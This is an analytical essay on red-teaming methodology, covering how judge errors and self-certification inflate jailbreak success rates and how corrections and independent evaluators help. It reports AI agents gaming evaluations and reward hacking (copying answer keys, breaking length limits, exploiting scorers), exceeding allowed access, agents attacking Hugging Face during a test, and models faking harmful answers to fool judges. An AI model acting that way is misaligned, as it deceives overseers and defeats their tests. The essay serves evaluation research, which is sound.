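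It is also hard to find a judge that never counts a failed attack as a success. The judge in *ATTCK-R* does so for about one in eight failed attacks, and even code that checks for the right PIN will accept a response that lists all 10,000 possible PINs.

Selection favours the judge's mistakes when false successes are easier to produce than real ones. Suppose again that an in-loop judge accepts any four-digit number as the PIN. One line of questioning extracts the real PIN in 1% of attempts, and another gets the agent to invent a number in 10%. If the attacker tries each 500 times, the judge reports about 55 successes, of which 5 are real. An attacker that follows the scores will then use only the second line of questioning, and its next 1,000 attempts will produce about 100 reported successes and no real PINs. The judge's precision falls from 9% to zero even though its rule hasn't changed.

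If the agent invented numbers in only 0.1% of attempts, the attacker would move towards the questions that extract the PIN, and the judge's precision would rise. So a loop can improve the quality of its successes, and the third premise doesn't always hold. But as the target becomes more robust, real successes become rarer, while the judge's mistakes may stay just as easy to trigger. Self-certification is therefore likely to be least reliable on robust targets, which are the ones developers most want to certify as safe.

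Franco's figures partly fit this account. The same scorer steered all the attacks on the two older targets:

| Attack | Flagged successes confirmed, Opus 4.8 | Flagged successes confirmed, Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persuasion, one attempt without feedback | 55.2% | 54.1% |
| TAP, a tree search guided by scores | 54.4% | 59.9% |
| PAIR, repeated rewriting | 15.5% | 29.6% |

PAIR gives the scorer's mistakes the most chances to accumulate, and the panel confirmed the smallest share of its claimed successes. But TAP also selects by score and did about as well as the attack with no feedback, and the PAIR runs covered only some of the harm categories, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Against Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed 333 of 4,346 PAIR attempts as successes, or 7.7%. Since it confirmed 15.5% of the attempts the scorer flagged, the scorer must have flagged about 2,150, which would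 have given a success rate of about 49% without the panel.

The conclusion applies to the attacks that the judge accepted. The overall reported success rate isn't necessarily too high, because a judge also misses real successes. With the error rates estimated in *ATTCK-R*, the reported rate would be too low whenever more than about 44% of attacks actually worked.

### What speaks for the attacker and its judge

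Sometimes only the attacker has the information needed to recognize that an attack succeeded. For example, the agent might reveal the PIN as the answer to a sum that the attacker set, and code that looks for the four digits would miss it. A tester can use the attacker's information without letting it decide whether the attack succeeded. After the attack, the attacker gives the PIN, and code compares that answer with the real one. An invented number fails this test, and allowing only one answer prevents the attacker from passing by listing all 10,000 possible PINs.

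This solution only works when the goal has a hidden answer. A request for harmful advice has none, so the tester has to write down in advance what would count as success. Users of Strands Agents supply these criteria, and the judge scores every conversation against them. The criteria define the attacker's intent before the search begins, when the attacker has no results to fit it to.

The need for speed is a stronger objection. A loop that waited for a person after every message would be very slow, and even five model calls per attempt would be expensive over hundreds of thousands of attempts. But only the final verdict has to be independent. Franco's panel judged only the 6,840 attempts that the fast scorer had flagged, so it never saw the successful attacks that the scorer missed. A lenient threshold in the loop reduces the number of attacks the scorer misses, and judging a sample of the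 rejected attempts helps estimate how many it misses.

An accurate in-loop judge may also be good enough. If code compares the attacker's single answer with the PIN, a second judge adds little. The classifier that steered AgenticRed was right about most of the attacks it counted as successes. Replacing a good judge with a poor but independent one can make matters worse. In *ATTCK-R*, using the weakest candidate judge for the final verdict would have made that verdict independent but lowered the F1 score from 86% to 62%.

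It is hard to know whether the judge is accurate on the attacks in question. Franco used one scorer model for all but one of the campaigns, and the panel confirmed from 15.5% to 71.8% of the successes it flagged. A judge's precision on one attack or target is therefore weak evidence of its precision on another. To trust the in-loop judge, a tester needs someone else to label a sample of its successes from the same run. The verdict then rests on those labels, so this defence of self-certification relies on an independent check.

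Independent judges can make the same mistakes, which limits how much a second model can help. Suppose the in-loop judge flags 100 attempts, of which 30 really succeeded, and a second judge confirms all 30. If the second judge also accepts 10% of the 70 failures, it accepts 37 attempts in total, and 81% of them are real successes. If it shares most of the first judge's blind spots and accepts 80% of the failures, it accepts 86 attempts, and only 35% are real successes. Only a check by people or by well-designed code can establish how much the two judges' errors differ, and therefore how much the second judge helps.

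Adding judges doesn't automatically solve this. An earlier version of Franco's panel had three members, one of which confirmed 99% to 100% of the cases it judged. The five members of the current panel also differ in strictness. Gemini 3.8 Flash called 20% of the flagged attempts harmful, while the other four ranged from 58% to 67%. The voting rule therefore has a large effect on the success rate and even changes the ranking of the models. On the attacks that all three targets faced, the success rate against Opus 4.8 was 10.4% if one vote was enough, 5.8% if four were required and 1.4% if all five were. The least robust of the three models was Opus 4.8 when one or two votes were required, but the newer Fable 5.1 when three or more were.

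The older version of the Strands documentation describes the opposite of Franco's rule. If a user adds several evaluators, an attack counts as a breach when any one of them flags it. This catches more real breaches but also lets through every evaluator's false positives. It suits a developer who will investigate each reported breach, whereas Franco's stricter rule is better for publishing a breach rate.

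Two judges that had no part in the search can also disagree about what success means, so an independent judge still needs a definition that fits the goal. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) scored the same 12 million responses with two safety classifiers, and the success rate was 4.4% under the lenient classifier and 0.3% or less under the strict one. The definition of success also depends on more than which model does the judging. Mu compared published evaluation methods and ran every method that needed a general-purpose language model on the same one, so that any differences came from the methods themselves. Nguyen and colleagues add that a judge can rank attacks in the wrong order if its error rates vary between attack methods.

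### Five kinds of independence

A judge can differ from the attacker in its model, context, access to the attacker's reasoning, role in the search and the organisation that runs it. A judge may be independent in one of these respects but not in another, as five possible judges for the PIN test show. "Yes" means the judge is independent in that respect.

| Judge | Different model | Different context | No sight of attacker's reasoning | Never used as a reward | Different organisation |
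| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The attacker, at the end of its own conversation | no | no | no | yes | no |
| The attacker's model in a new conversation, with only the agent's replies | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Another model that reads the attacker's notes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| PIN-matching code that rewarded the attacker | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| An outside firm that reruns the same code | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

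The outside firm could mislead a buyer most easily, because its name on the report suggests an independent verdict even though the verdict comes from the code that the attacker learned to satisfy.

The usual reason for choosing a different model is self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng studied how this bias relates to a model's ability to recognise its own writing. *UDA* (2025) had several models judge answers to the same questions and compared each model's judgement of its own answers with the other models' judgements. The bias varied widely, from 90% in a model's favour to 38% against it.

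A judge's high score for its own answer may be deserved. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that without human scores, researchers can mistake a real difference in quality for bias, and *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) raises the same problem for judges that handle images as well as text. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold" judgements that stand in for their real quality, and counting only the difference as self-preference.

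The self-preference studies apply most directly when the judge and the target are the same model, because the judge then grades its own replies and will overlook leaks if it is lenient. When the judge and the attacker are the same model, that model writes the message and grades another model's reply, which the studies don't measure. Franco's one campaign with this second arrangement, a tree search against Fable 5.1, had the highest confirmation rate, 93.8%.

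That result doesn't show that the arrangement is sound, because the target and the attacker model were also new in that campaign, and a scorer that flags only the most obvious successes will have a high confirmation rate however many it misses. But it does make self-preference a weak reason to distrust an attacker's model as judge. A better reason is that a model that misinterprets a reply while attacking will probably misinterpret it again while judging. Similar models may make the same mistake, so Franco's panel carries some of this risk, since one of its five members belongs to the same Qwen family as the attackers and the scorers.

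The same model may judge an action differently in a new conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models check actions in four sets of coding and tool-use tasks. The models overlooked risky or incorrect actions more often when they had produced them earlier in the same conversation than when a user presented them in a new one. This suggests that an attacker grading its latest attempt would be too ready to count it as a success, and that a target asked whether it had just leaked the PIN could miss the leak. Khullar and colleagues tested neither case, but grading in a new conversation is an easy precaution.

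They also found that telling a model it had written the action didn't by itself make it lenient. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels can bias a judge in either direction, and according to *UDA*, real names reduce self-preference in large models and increase it in small ones. The judge doesn't need to know who wrote what, so a tester can leave the names out.

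Whether the judge should see the attacker's reasoning is a harder question. An attacker might write in its notes that the target "confirmed" the PIN by hesitating, and a judge that reads this first may accept it. But the notes may also point to a real leak that the judge would otherwise miss. A sensible compromise is to have the judge reach a verdict from the target's replies and actions alone, then read the notes only for specific claims it can check.

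The argument against self-certification applies most directly to a judge whose scores have been used to reward the attacker. An attacker can't learn to exploit a judge whose scores it never receives, though it may exploit a weakness in that judge by accident if the judge that rewards it has the same weakness. A separate final judge also gradually loses its independence if the developer reads its verdicts, changes the attacker to improve them and runs the test again, because the verdicts then shape the attacker through a slower feedback loop.

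### Outside evaluators

A developer that attacks its own model has an interest in the result, whichever software it uses. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments help to confirm safety claims and guard against blind spots. But much depends on what outsiders may test. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, experts at the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a "universal" jailbreak that got around GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own campaigns with external red-teamers confirmed the fix. The institute couldn't properly test the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of tests it had organised itself.

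Outsiders can also reject a developer's reading of its own evidence. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the size and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic used as evidence.

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that in early October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic said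 this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

The first arrangements differ considerably in access and scope. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices in October, with nearly the same access as the company's own risk evaluators. Anthropic can't veto their publications, but it can require them to black out passages in a few categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly if it considers the cuts excessive. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, for short projects with a narrower scope. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of the pledge, because the evaluators lack employee-level access and none of them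 will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Evaluators can have financial ties to the labs they assess. Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR access to models and free usage.

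Even an outside evaluator with full access and no conflict of interest has to use existing judges. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators and AI companies said that the science of evaluation is far from adequate. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to multi-agent systems, because more can vary between tests.

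## How attackers exploit the scoring

An attacker that learns from a score can find ways to raise it without a real success, no matter who runs the test. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems met an objective in unintended ways, distinguishes flaws in the objective from flaws in the environment. In red-teaming, the target can also produce a false success by giving an answer that only looks harmful. The table shows how each of these could produce a false success in the PIN test, where the PIN is 7306.

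| What raises the score | In the PIN test | Sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rule that the check applies too literally | the rule forbids "any digit of the PIN", and the agent says that the shop opens at 7 | people who read the successes disagree with the check, usually about the same rule |
| An attack that already contains the answer | an attacker that knows the PIN asks the agent to repeat 7306 | the forbidden content is in the attack as well as the reply |
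| Wording that the judge rewards | the agent talks about "confidential credentials" without giving any digits, and a judge model raises its score | a second measure of success doesn't move |
| Access that the threat model rules out | the attacker edits the system message | something has changed that the attacker had no right to change |
| A flaw in the test software | the attacker finds the PIN in a log of an earlier run | the attacker also "achieves" a goal that is impossible |
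| A false answer from the target | the agent invents a PIN | the answer doesn't match the facts |

Readers can rarely detect any of this from the success rate alone. *REPRO* (2026), a method that evolves attack prompts, reports an attack success rate of 100%. The paper notes that when the judge wrongly accepts a reply, the search records the request as solved and never returns to it, so the error doesn't show up as variation in the results. The paper's own check found no false positives, but it cautions that the check can't put a limit on the share of false successes, because the judge being checked had steered the search.

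### Rules that a check applies too literally

In one of GPT-Red's test cases, the system message told the target to keep a PIN and a password secret, and never to output Unicode emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attacker ignored both secrets and asked for a reply in Chinese. Wallace and colleagues say that a Chinese reply fails the code check that enforces the symbol rule, and that their attacker models often exploit ambiguous edge cases like this.

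The Unicode standard, which gives each character in the world's writing systems a number, classes Chinese characters as letters. Someone could still call every character on a screen a Unicode symbol, but whoever wrote a rule against Unicode symbols probably wanted to keep smiley faces out of the replies. A Chinese-speaking customer might send the same request without intending an attack.

In some test cases, the attacker's goal is to break any one of the target's instructions, so one badly worded rule is enough for it to succeed. A company that reads "the attacker broke the system message" in a report may then worry about a PIN that was never at risk. Counting successes separately for each rule would show where they come from. Before the search begins, a tester can also run ordinary customer messages in several languages through the same check. If harmless messages fail, the rule or the code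 needs repair.

Another of GPT-Red's test cases is harder to classify. The system message requires replies in valid JSON, a data format in which every opening bracket needs a closing one, and the user asks for an object with at least 50 nested levels. Language models are poor at counting, so the target may leave a bracket unmatched. The check correctly marks the rule as broken, but the target may well have been trying to follow it. That is a real defect for a company that needs valid JSON, but it is little evidence of whether the target will let a user override the system message, which the test was meant to measure.

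Wallace and colleagues kept a set of attacks that exploit ambiguity in the task or the reward code, and they use it as one of their robustness benchmarks. A model could improve on that benchmark by learning how the code applies each rule. In the Chinese example, the model would refuse to answer in Chinese, which would make it less useful to customers. The researchers acknowledge that ambiguity and errors in the reward sometimes prevent any model from reaching 100% on their evaluations.

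### Attacks that contain the forbidden answer

Jailbreaks have no fixed string, such as a PIN, to search for, so GPT-Red's training uses a rubric that measures how close the target's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. An attacker can score well by writing the harmful content itself and asking the target to translate it. Wallace and colleagues reject attacks that already contain disallowed content and ask only for a superficial change, because the reply gives the user no materially new information.

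A judge that sees only the reply can't tell whether its harmful content came from the attack, so it has to see the attack as well. A tester could score the attack with the same rubric and give credit only for what the reply adds. But superficial changes can be hard to distinguish from real help. If the attacker submits faulty instructions for something dangerous and the target corrects them, the two texts may look much alike even though the correction matters a great deal. A filter that rejects this attack hides a real weakness, and the attacker stops looking for similar attacks because they earn no credit.

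A second filter rejects attacks that don't resemble plausible user conversations. This probably removes a lot of strange text that gets high scores it doesn't deserve. It also narrows the threat model, because a real adversary doesn't have to write like an ordinary user. A low success rate under this filter is therefore little evidence that attacks made of odd or garbled text would fail.

### Wording that the judge rewards

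*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example from outside red-teaming of an optimiser exploiting a judge's preferences. The optimiser is a language model that repeatedly rewrites the instructions of another model, which reviews contracts and compliance documents. A judge model compares the reviewer's explanations with those of human experts. The judge gave great weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser rewrote the instructions to make every explanation begin with boilerplate full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although according to Wahi the reviewer became no better at finding defects.

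Wahi gives no figures for the unchanged ability to find defects. The compliance suites in which the judge graded explanations had at most 19 cases each. No single total of 19 or fewer can produce both 23.1% and 80.0%, so the two rates probably cover different numbers of cases. The episode is good evidence that an optimiser can find which words a judge rewards without being given them, but it is a poor guide to the usual size of the effect.

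A red-teaming attacker could do the same by steering the target towards phrases that the attacker's judge associates with harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) calls this explicit judge hacking, to distinguish it from false positives that arise by chance in repeated sampling. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), which trains its attacker on a model's scores, calls reward hacking a fundamental challenge for such training. As a precaution, the researchers used a separate judge for the final test and had people check the scores.

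Some of the improvement can still be real. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) had people label replies that the in-loop judge had counted as successes, then used the labels to correct the success rate. The rate fell, especially against a more robust target, but the optimised attacks still clearly outperformed the method they started from.

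### Forbidden access and faulty test software

Wallace and colleagues report that attackers can cheat in many ways by editing material that a real adversary couldn't reach. For example, an adversary may control some of the text on a web page, but not how the agent's search tool works. The training software, rather than the attacker, therefore usually inserts the attack, and if the attacker replaces an image that the target needs for its task, the new image must preserve the relevant facts.

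The zero reward for invalid attacks removes the incentive to cheat only when the software's checks catch the cheating. Wallace and colleagues assessed the checks "qualitatively" and call them highly effective, but that assessment doesn't show how many rewarded attacks were invalid. Even a rare miss can matter, because training makes any rewarded behavior more common.

In a similar arrangement in Wahi's later system, a language model must approve any change to the instructions, but code checks can overrule its approval. Wahi reports that over about 50 rounds, the checks rejected or reversed 13 changes, three of which told the reviewer to read files or run commands. This count doesn't measure how many bad changes the checks missed.

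The attacker can also break rules that the code doesn't enforce. In *Claudini* (2026), the language model Claude Opus 4.6 worked as a research agent that invented and improved attack algorithms. It tried to lower the loss, which measures how far the target is from producing a chosen text. After about 95 versions in one run, the agent had exhausted its legitimate ideas and began to game the evaluation. It exceeded a fixed limit on the attack's length, searched for lucky random starting values, and started new runs from the best result of earlier ones. The loss fell sharply on the examples used for development, but the attacks didn't work on examples that the researchers had held back.

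Held-back examples don't catch a shortcut that exploits a flaw they share with the rest of the benchmark, so a tester also needs a task without that flaw. In another run, GPT-5.5 took only eight attempts to find a quirk of the benchmark that let it lower the loss without improving the attack algorithm. The held-back examples had the same quirk, and the entry that exploited it reached a loss of 0.04 on them, compared with 0.24 for the best legitimate entry. On a different task, prompt injection against another model, the entry with the shortcut did worse than older methods with well-tuned settings.

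The software that runs a test sometimes exposes the expected answers. Some of Wahi's agents could read files in a workspace that still held the results of earlier evaluations. They copied the expected answers from those files and scored 47 out of 47 on a contract-analysis suite. Without file access, the same system scored 68.1%. Wahi discovered the copying because the agents had "passed" a defective case. Its expected answer treated an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, a conclusion they would not have reached by honestly analysing the contract.

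A red-teaming test could deliberately include an impossible case, such as an agent that holds no PIN, paired with code that looks for a particular four-digit one. If the code reports a success, the digits must have come from the test files, the attack or a guess. The test would also expose an attacker that gets the agent to list all 10,000 possible PINs.

Error handling can improve a score even when nobody has found an answer key. In an early version of one of Wahi's systems, the optimiser replaced a judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software gave every item a default score of 3 out of 5. These scores were slightly closer to the human ratings than the original judge's, with an average error of 0.92 instead of 0.96, so the software selected the broken version as the best. Only a human audit caught the mistake. In red-teaming, a run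 that times out or returns unreadable output should count as missing, because any default label can become a target for the optimiser.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing answer keys.

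### When a search for the PIN is a valid attack

GPT-Red narrowed down a four-digit PIN through practice queries. None of these queries had to break the access rules, because a customer could send the same kind of message. Whether the search as a whole is a valid attack depends on whether the threat model allows that many queries.

Suppose each reply reveals only which half of the remaining range contains the PIN. Fourteen replies are then enough to find one PIN among 10,000, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384. After three replies, 1,250 candidates remain. If the agent permanently blocks a customer after three messages, an attacker with one account can't complete the search, so a test that allows 14 queries exaggerates the danger. But the search reveals a serious weakness if the attacker can keep opening new conversations and the PIN stays the same, because sending 14 messages then takes almost no effort.

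The practice queries have to count towards the limit. GPT-Red's training discards the practice runs, but the attacker keeps what it learned from them. If it learned the PIN, it could put the PIN in its final message and ask the agent to repeat it, and the code checking the reply would find the right digits. Running the final attack afresh doesn't prevent this if the agent still holds the same PIN.

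If the threat model allows only a few queries, the tester can change the PIN before the final run, so that the attacker can reuse its method but not the old PIN. Changing the PIN would be a mistake under a generous limit, because a real company's PIN stays the same between messages and the change would hide an attack that works. Wallace and colleagues say only that the attacker has "a limited number of queries", and don't say whether they counted this search as a success.

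If the company forbids the agent to give any information about the PIN, the limit is irrelevant, because the first reply that narrows the range already breaks the rule. But code that looks for the full PIN can't enforce that rule. It would label all 14 replies as failures while the attacker learned the whole PIN, because none of them contains it. If the attacker has to state the PIN at the end, the tester can detect the leak, and the number of queries, including practice, shows which adversaries could reproduce it.

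### Targets that give false answers

If a target model invents a PIN, code can catch it by comparing the number with the real one. Harmful requests usually have no reference answer to check against. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) studies answers that sound harmful but contain deliberate errors that make them useless. In one example, a model gave instructions for making two chemicals that don't exist.

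To test whether models would choose to answer this way, the researchers first gave more than 80 of them harmful requests and asked them to refuse, comply or only pretend to comply. Many chose pretending over refusing, while others, including GPT-5, almost never pretended. Model size, reasoning and a general tendency to lie didn't explain the differences. Because the prompt offered pretence as an option and gave an example of it, these results don't show how often models pretend unprompted.

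In a second experiment, Panfilov and colleagues told the models to write convincing fakes and submitted them to eight widely used judges. The fakes fooled all eight to some degree, and more capable models wrote better ones. StrongREJECT, which Yuan and colleagues used as a second judge to check AgenticRed, was among those fooled, although its designers meant it to separate accurate answers from merely compliant ones. The original Llama Guard did best, but the researchers attributed this to how rarely it labels anything harmful, which also makes it miss many real successes.

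False answers can mislead the attacker during the search as well as the judge at the end. In one experiment, researchers ran a gradient-based attack on Qwen3-32B, an open model, with 50 harmful requests. When they instructed the model to fake its answers, refusals disappeared and a standard classifier soon counted the replies as harmful. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, flagged 96% of those replies as deceptive. When the model instead had an ordinary safety prompt and complied with a request, the probe classed its answer as honest.

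The reliability of the 96% figure depends on the probe, because nobody tested whether the instructions in the replies would work. The researchers had validated the probe on school mathematics problems rewritten to involve harmful topics, where a wrong answer is easy to recognise. Its F1 score on these problems was 73% for Qwen3-32B. In a separate test, it flagged 99.9% of the model's faked answers to harmful requests and only 0.5% of its answers to ordinary requests. This is strong evidence that most of the replies were fakes, but the exact percentage is less certain.

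A tester who mistakes fakes for successes will overestimate the danger from those replies, but may also miss a real danger, because a search that stops at the first accepted reply won't show whether a different attack would have produced working instructions. Developers with access to a model's internals can use probes. In the researchers' tests, GPT-5 detected deception about as well as the probes did by reading the models' written reasoning. Neither method is reliable if that reasoning doesn't reflect what the model is doing. A tester who sees only the replies needs to have an expert check them or substitute tasks with known answers, such as the mathematics problems.

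Panfilov and colleagues note that a developer could deliberately use false answers to frustrate attackers. They advise against it, partly because a model encouraged to deceive malicious users might deceive others too.

### How well judges detect reward hacking

Judges can be good at recognising exploits when they have the right evidence. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave coding agents 154 difficult programming problems in a workspace where they could easily cheat by copying expected answers into their programs or editing the tests. The researchers then asked several language models to judge from each problem and submitted program whether the agent had cheated, and reviewed by hand every submission that any automatic method had flagged.

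On problems with clear requirements, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no known errors as judges, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. Running the programs on more hidden tests added little, partly because some programs that didn't solve the general problem passed those tests too. But the 308 submissions used to compare the judges contained only 11 or 12 real cases of cheating, depending on which of the researchers' figures one uses. The researchers checked only a sample of the submissions that nothing had flagged, so they could have missed some cases.

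Nine of the 154 problems were ambiguous, usually because the tests accepted only one of several correct answers. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 each misclassified four of the 18 submissions for these problems, according to the reviewers, although Gabor and colleagues say that nearly all of GPT-5's classifications were defensible. OpenAI's coding agent also cheated much more often on ambiguous problems, copying expected answers on four of the nine but on only one of the 145 clear ones. Ambiguous rules therefore encourage exploits and make them harder to judge, as with the ban on Unicode symbols.

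The judges in *EvilGenie* had two advantages over a judge inside a red-teaming loop. They could read the program used to cheat, where copied answers are often easy to see, whereas a judge that reads only a target's reply may have no such evidence. The agents also had received no feedback from the judges, so they could not learn what the judges would overlook. A red team can reproduce both conditions by giving a separate model the attack, the rules and the full record of each claimed success, asking it whether the attacker cheated, and withholding its verdicts from the attacker.

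## How judge errors inflate the success rate

A success rate can be badly wrong even if the attacker never learns to exploit the judge. Given enough attempts, a judge's occasional mistakes will make an unbreakable target look broken. The numbers in the examples below are invented unless a source is named. Most of the examples concern the PIN test with a language model as judge.

Let p be the chance that an attempt really extracts the PIN. Let s be the judge's detection rate, the share of real leaks that it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of failed attempts that it flags. The judge then flags an attempt with probability

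q = ps + (1 − p)f

The formula for repeated independent attempts then gives the chance that the judge flags at least one of N:

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

The precision, or share of flagged attempts that are real leaks, is ps/q.

Suppose the agent never leaks the PIN, so p = 0, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts. The apparent success rate per goal is 9.6% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 78% after 150. An attack allowed 150 attempts therefore appears to succeed about eight times as often as one allowed 10, although neither ever works. Nguyen and colleagues do the same calculation for 50 attempts and get 39.5%. They conclude that even after a judge passes a check on individual responses, the whole procedure also needs to be checked, including how it selects responses and counts goals.

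A more accurate judge helps only if it is unlikely to make even one error across all the attempts on a goal. To keep false successes below 5% of goals over 100 attempts, the judge can mistake only about one failed attempt in 2,000 for a success. Best-of-N, which keeps sampling answers to randomly altered versions of a request, made up to 10,000 attempts per request in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. At that number, a judge that errs once in 10,000 failures would still report success on 63% of unbreakable goals.

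The next table adds some real leaks. The judge detects 90% of them and still wrongly flags 1% of failed attempts as leaks. The attacker has 100 attempts per goal.

| Real success rate per attempt | Goals with a real leak | Goals reported as broken | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 63% | 85% | 48% |
| 0.2% | 18% | 69% | 15% |
| 0.02% | 2% | 64% | 2% |
| 0 | 0% | 63% | 0% |

Suppose the developer improves the agent and cuts the real success rate per attempt from 0.2% to 0.02%. The share of goals with a real leak falls from 18% to 2%, but because of the judge's errors, the reported rate falls only from 69% to 64%. In a test with 50 goals, that is a difference of two or three goals, which could easily be chance.

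These figures assume that the judge is equally likely to err on every goal. If its mistakes are concentrated on some goals, the inflation is smaller. With a false-positive rate of 2% on half the goals and zero on the rest, the average is still 1%, but 100 attempts per goal produce false successes on 43% of unbreakable goals instead of 63%. Running the same attack with the same budget on the impossible case suggested earlier, an agent that holds no PIN, measures the inflation directly.

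### Stopping at the first positive

Many searches stop working on a goal as soon as the judge flags an attempt. If 0.2% of attempts really succeed, a search that allows up to 100 attempts per goal stops on a flag for 69% of goals. Only 15% of those flagged attempts are real leaks, so the search ends with a real leak on 10.6% of all goals.

If someone checks each flagged attempt immediately and resumes the search after a false alarm, the same budget produces a confirmed leak on 1 − (1 − ps)ᴺ = 16.5% of goals. Stopping at the first flag misses more than a third of these leaks, because the average search then uses only 59 of its 100 attempts. So early stopping overstates success if nobody checks the flagged attempts, and understates what the attacker can do if someone checks them only at the end. Checking them during the search would take little work here, since the judge flags only about one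 attempt per goal.

A better final judge can't recover the lost leaks, because the attacker never made the remaining attempts. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a judge that decides when to stop also affects which responses a later judge sees. For example, the fast scorer decided when Franco's PAIR attack stopped, so the attack's confirmed rate of 7.7% against Opus 4.8 is probably lower than it would have been if the panel had decided.

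### Several positives per goal

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several positives for each goal before calling it broken. If each positive has the same chance of being real and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k positives is real is

1 − (1 − precision)ᵏ

People confirmed roughly 22% of the flagged responses in that paper as harmful. At a precision of 22%, a single positive has a 22% chance of being a real break. The chance that at least one is real rises to 71% with five positives and 92% with ten.

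However, positives on the same goal often share a cause. If the judge accepts any four-digit number and the agent keeps inventing numbers, ten positives are the same mistake made ten times. An attacker that builds on its flagged attempts makes this more likely, because its later attacks resemble the earlier ones. In the extreme case, the positives on a goal are either all real or all false, and ten give no more confidence than one. Ten positives could therefore justify anywhere from 22% to 92% confidence, and the count alone isn't enough to narrow that range.

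Even independent errors can mislead if no attack can achieve some of the goals. Against an agent that never leaks, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of failures will produce about ten positives in 1,000 attempts. All of them are false, so the precision on this goal is zero, even though the average over many goals is 22%.

Several judges can make the same mistake. For some harmful requests in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. Positive verdicts on very different attacks are probably more informative than repeated positive verdicts on one attack, although a flaw in the judge's definition of success would affect them all.

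### Correcting the reported rate

The simplest correction is to multiply the success rate by the judge's precision. In the early-stopping example, 69% × 15% gives 10.6%, the share of goals on which the search stopped at a real leak. The result doesn't estimate how many goals the attacker could have achieved with its full budget.

Multiplying by precision also overcorrects when a goal has several positives. At 22% precision, a goal with five positives counts as 0.22 of a success, but if the judge's errors are independent, the probability that at least one positive is real is 0.71. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N has the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest afterwards. If Best-of-N had several positives per request, part of that fall is due to the overcorrection.

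A second correction comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen proposed it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges. It uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the detection rate s, and its specificity, the share of failures that it correctly rejects, or 1 − f. Solving the equation for q gives

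estimated real rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge labels 30% of attempts as successes and has a sensitivity of 90%. If its specificity is 85%, the estimated real success rate is 0.15/0.75, or 20%. If its specificity is 75%, the estimate is 0.05/0.65, or 7.7%. At 70% specificity, false positives alone would explain the observed rate, and the estimate is zero.

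The correction stops working when the observed rate is lower than the false-positive rate, because the estimate becomes negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction outside red-teaming, sets such estimates to zero. There can still be real cases when the estimate is zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge reported no defects in a batch of conversations with transaction agents, although human reviewers confirmed 23. The formula can't recover missed cases when the judge flags nothing.

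Dividing by the correction's denominator also multiplies any error in the observed rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) calls this denominator J, which is 0 for a judge that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect judge. The error grows by a factor of 1/J, so one percentage point becomes 1.3 points when J is 0.75 and 5 points when J is 0.2. Fiedler recommends reporting J with every corrected rate and cites earlier work in epidemiology showing that the corrected estimate can have a larger average squared error than the raw one.

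#### Error rates from another target

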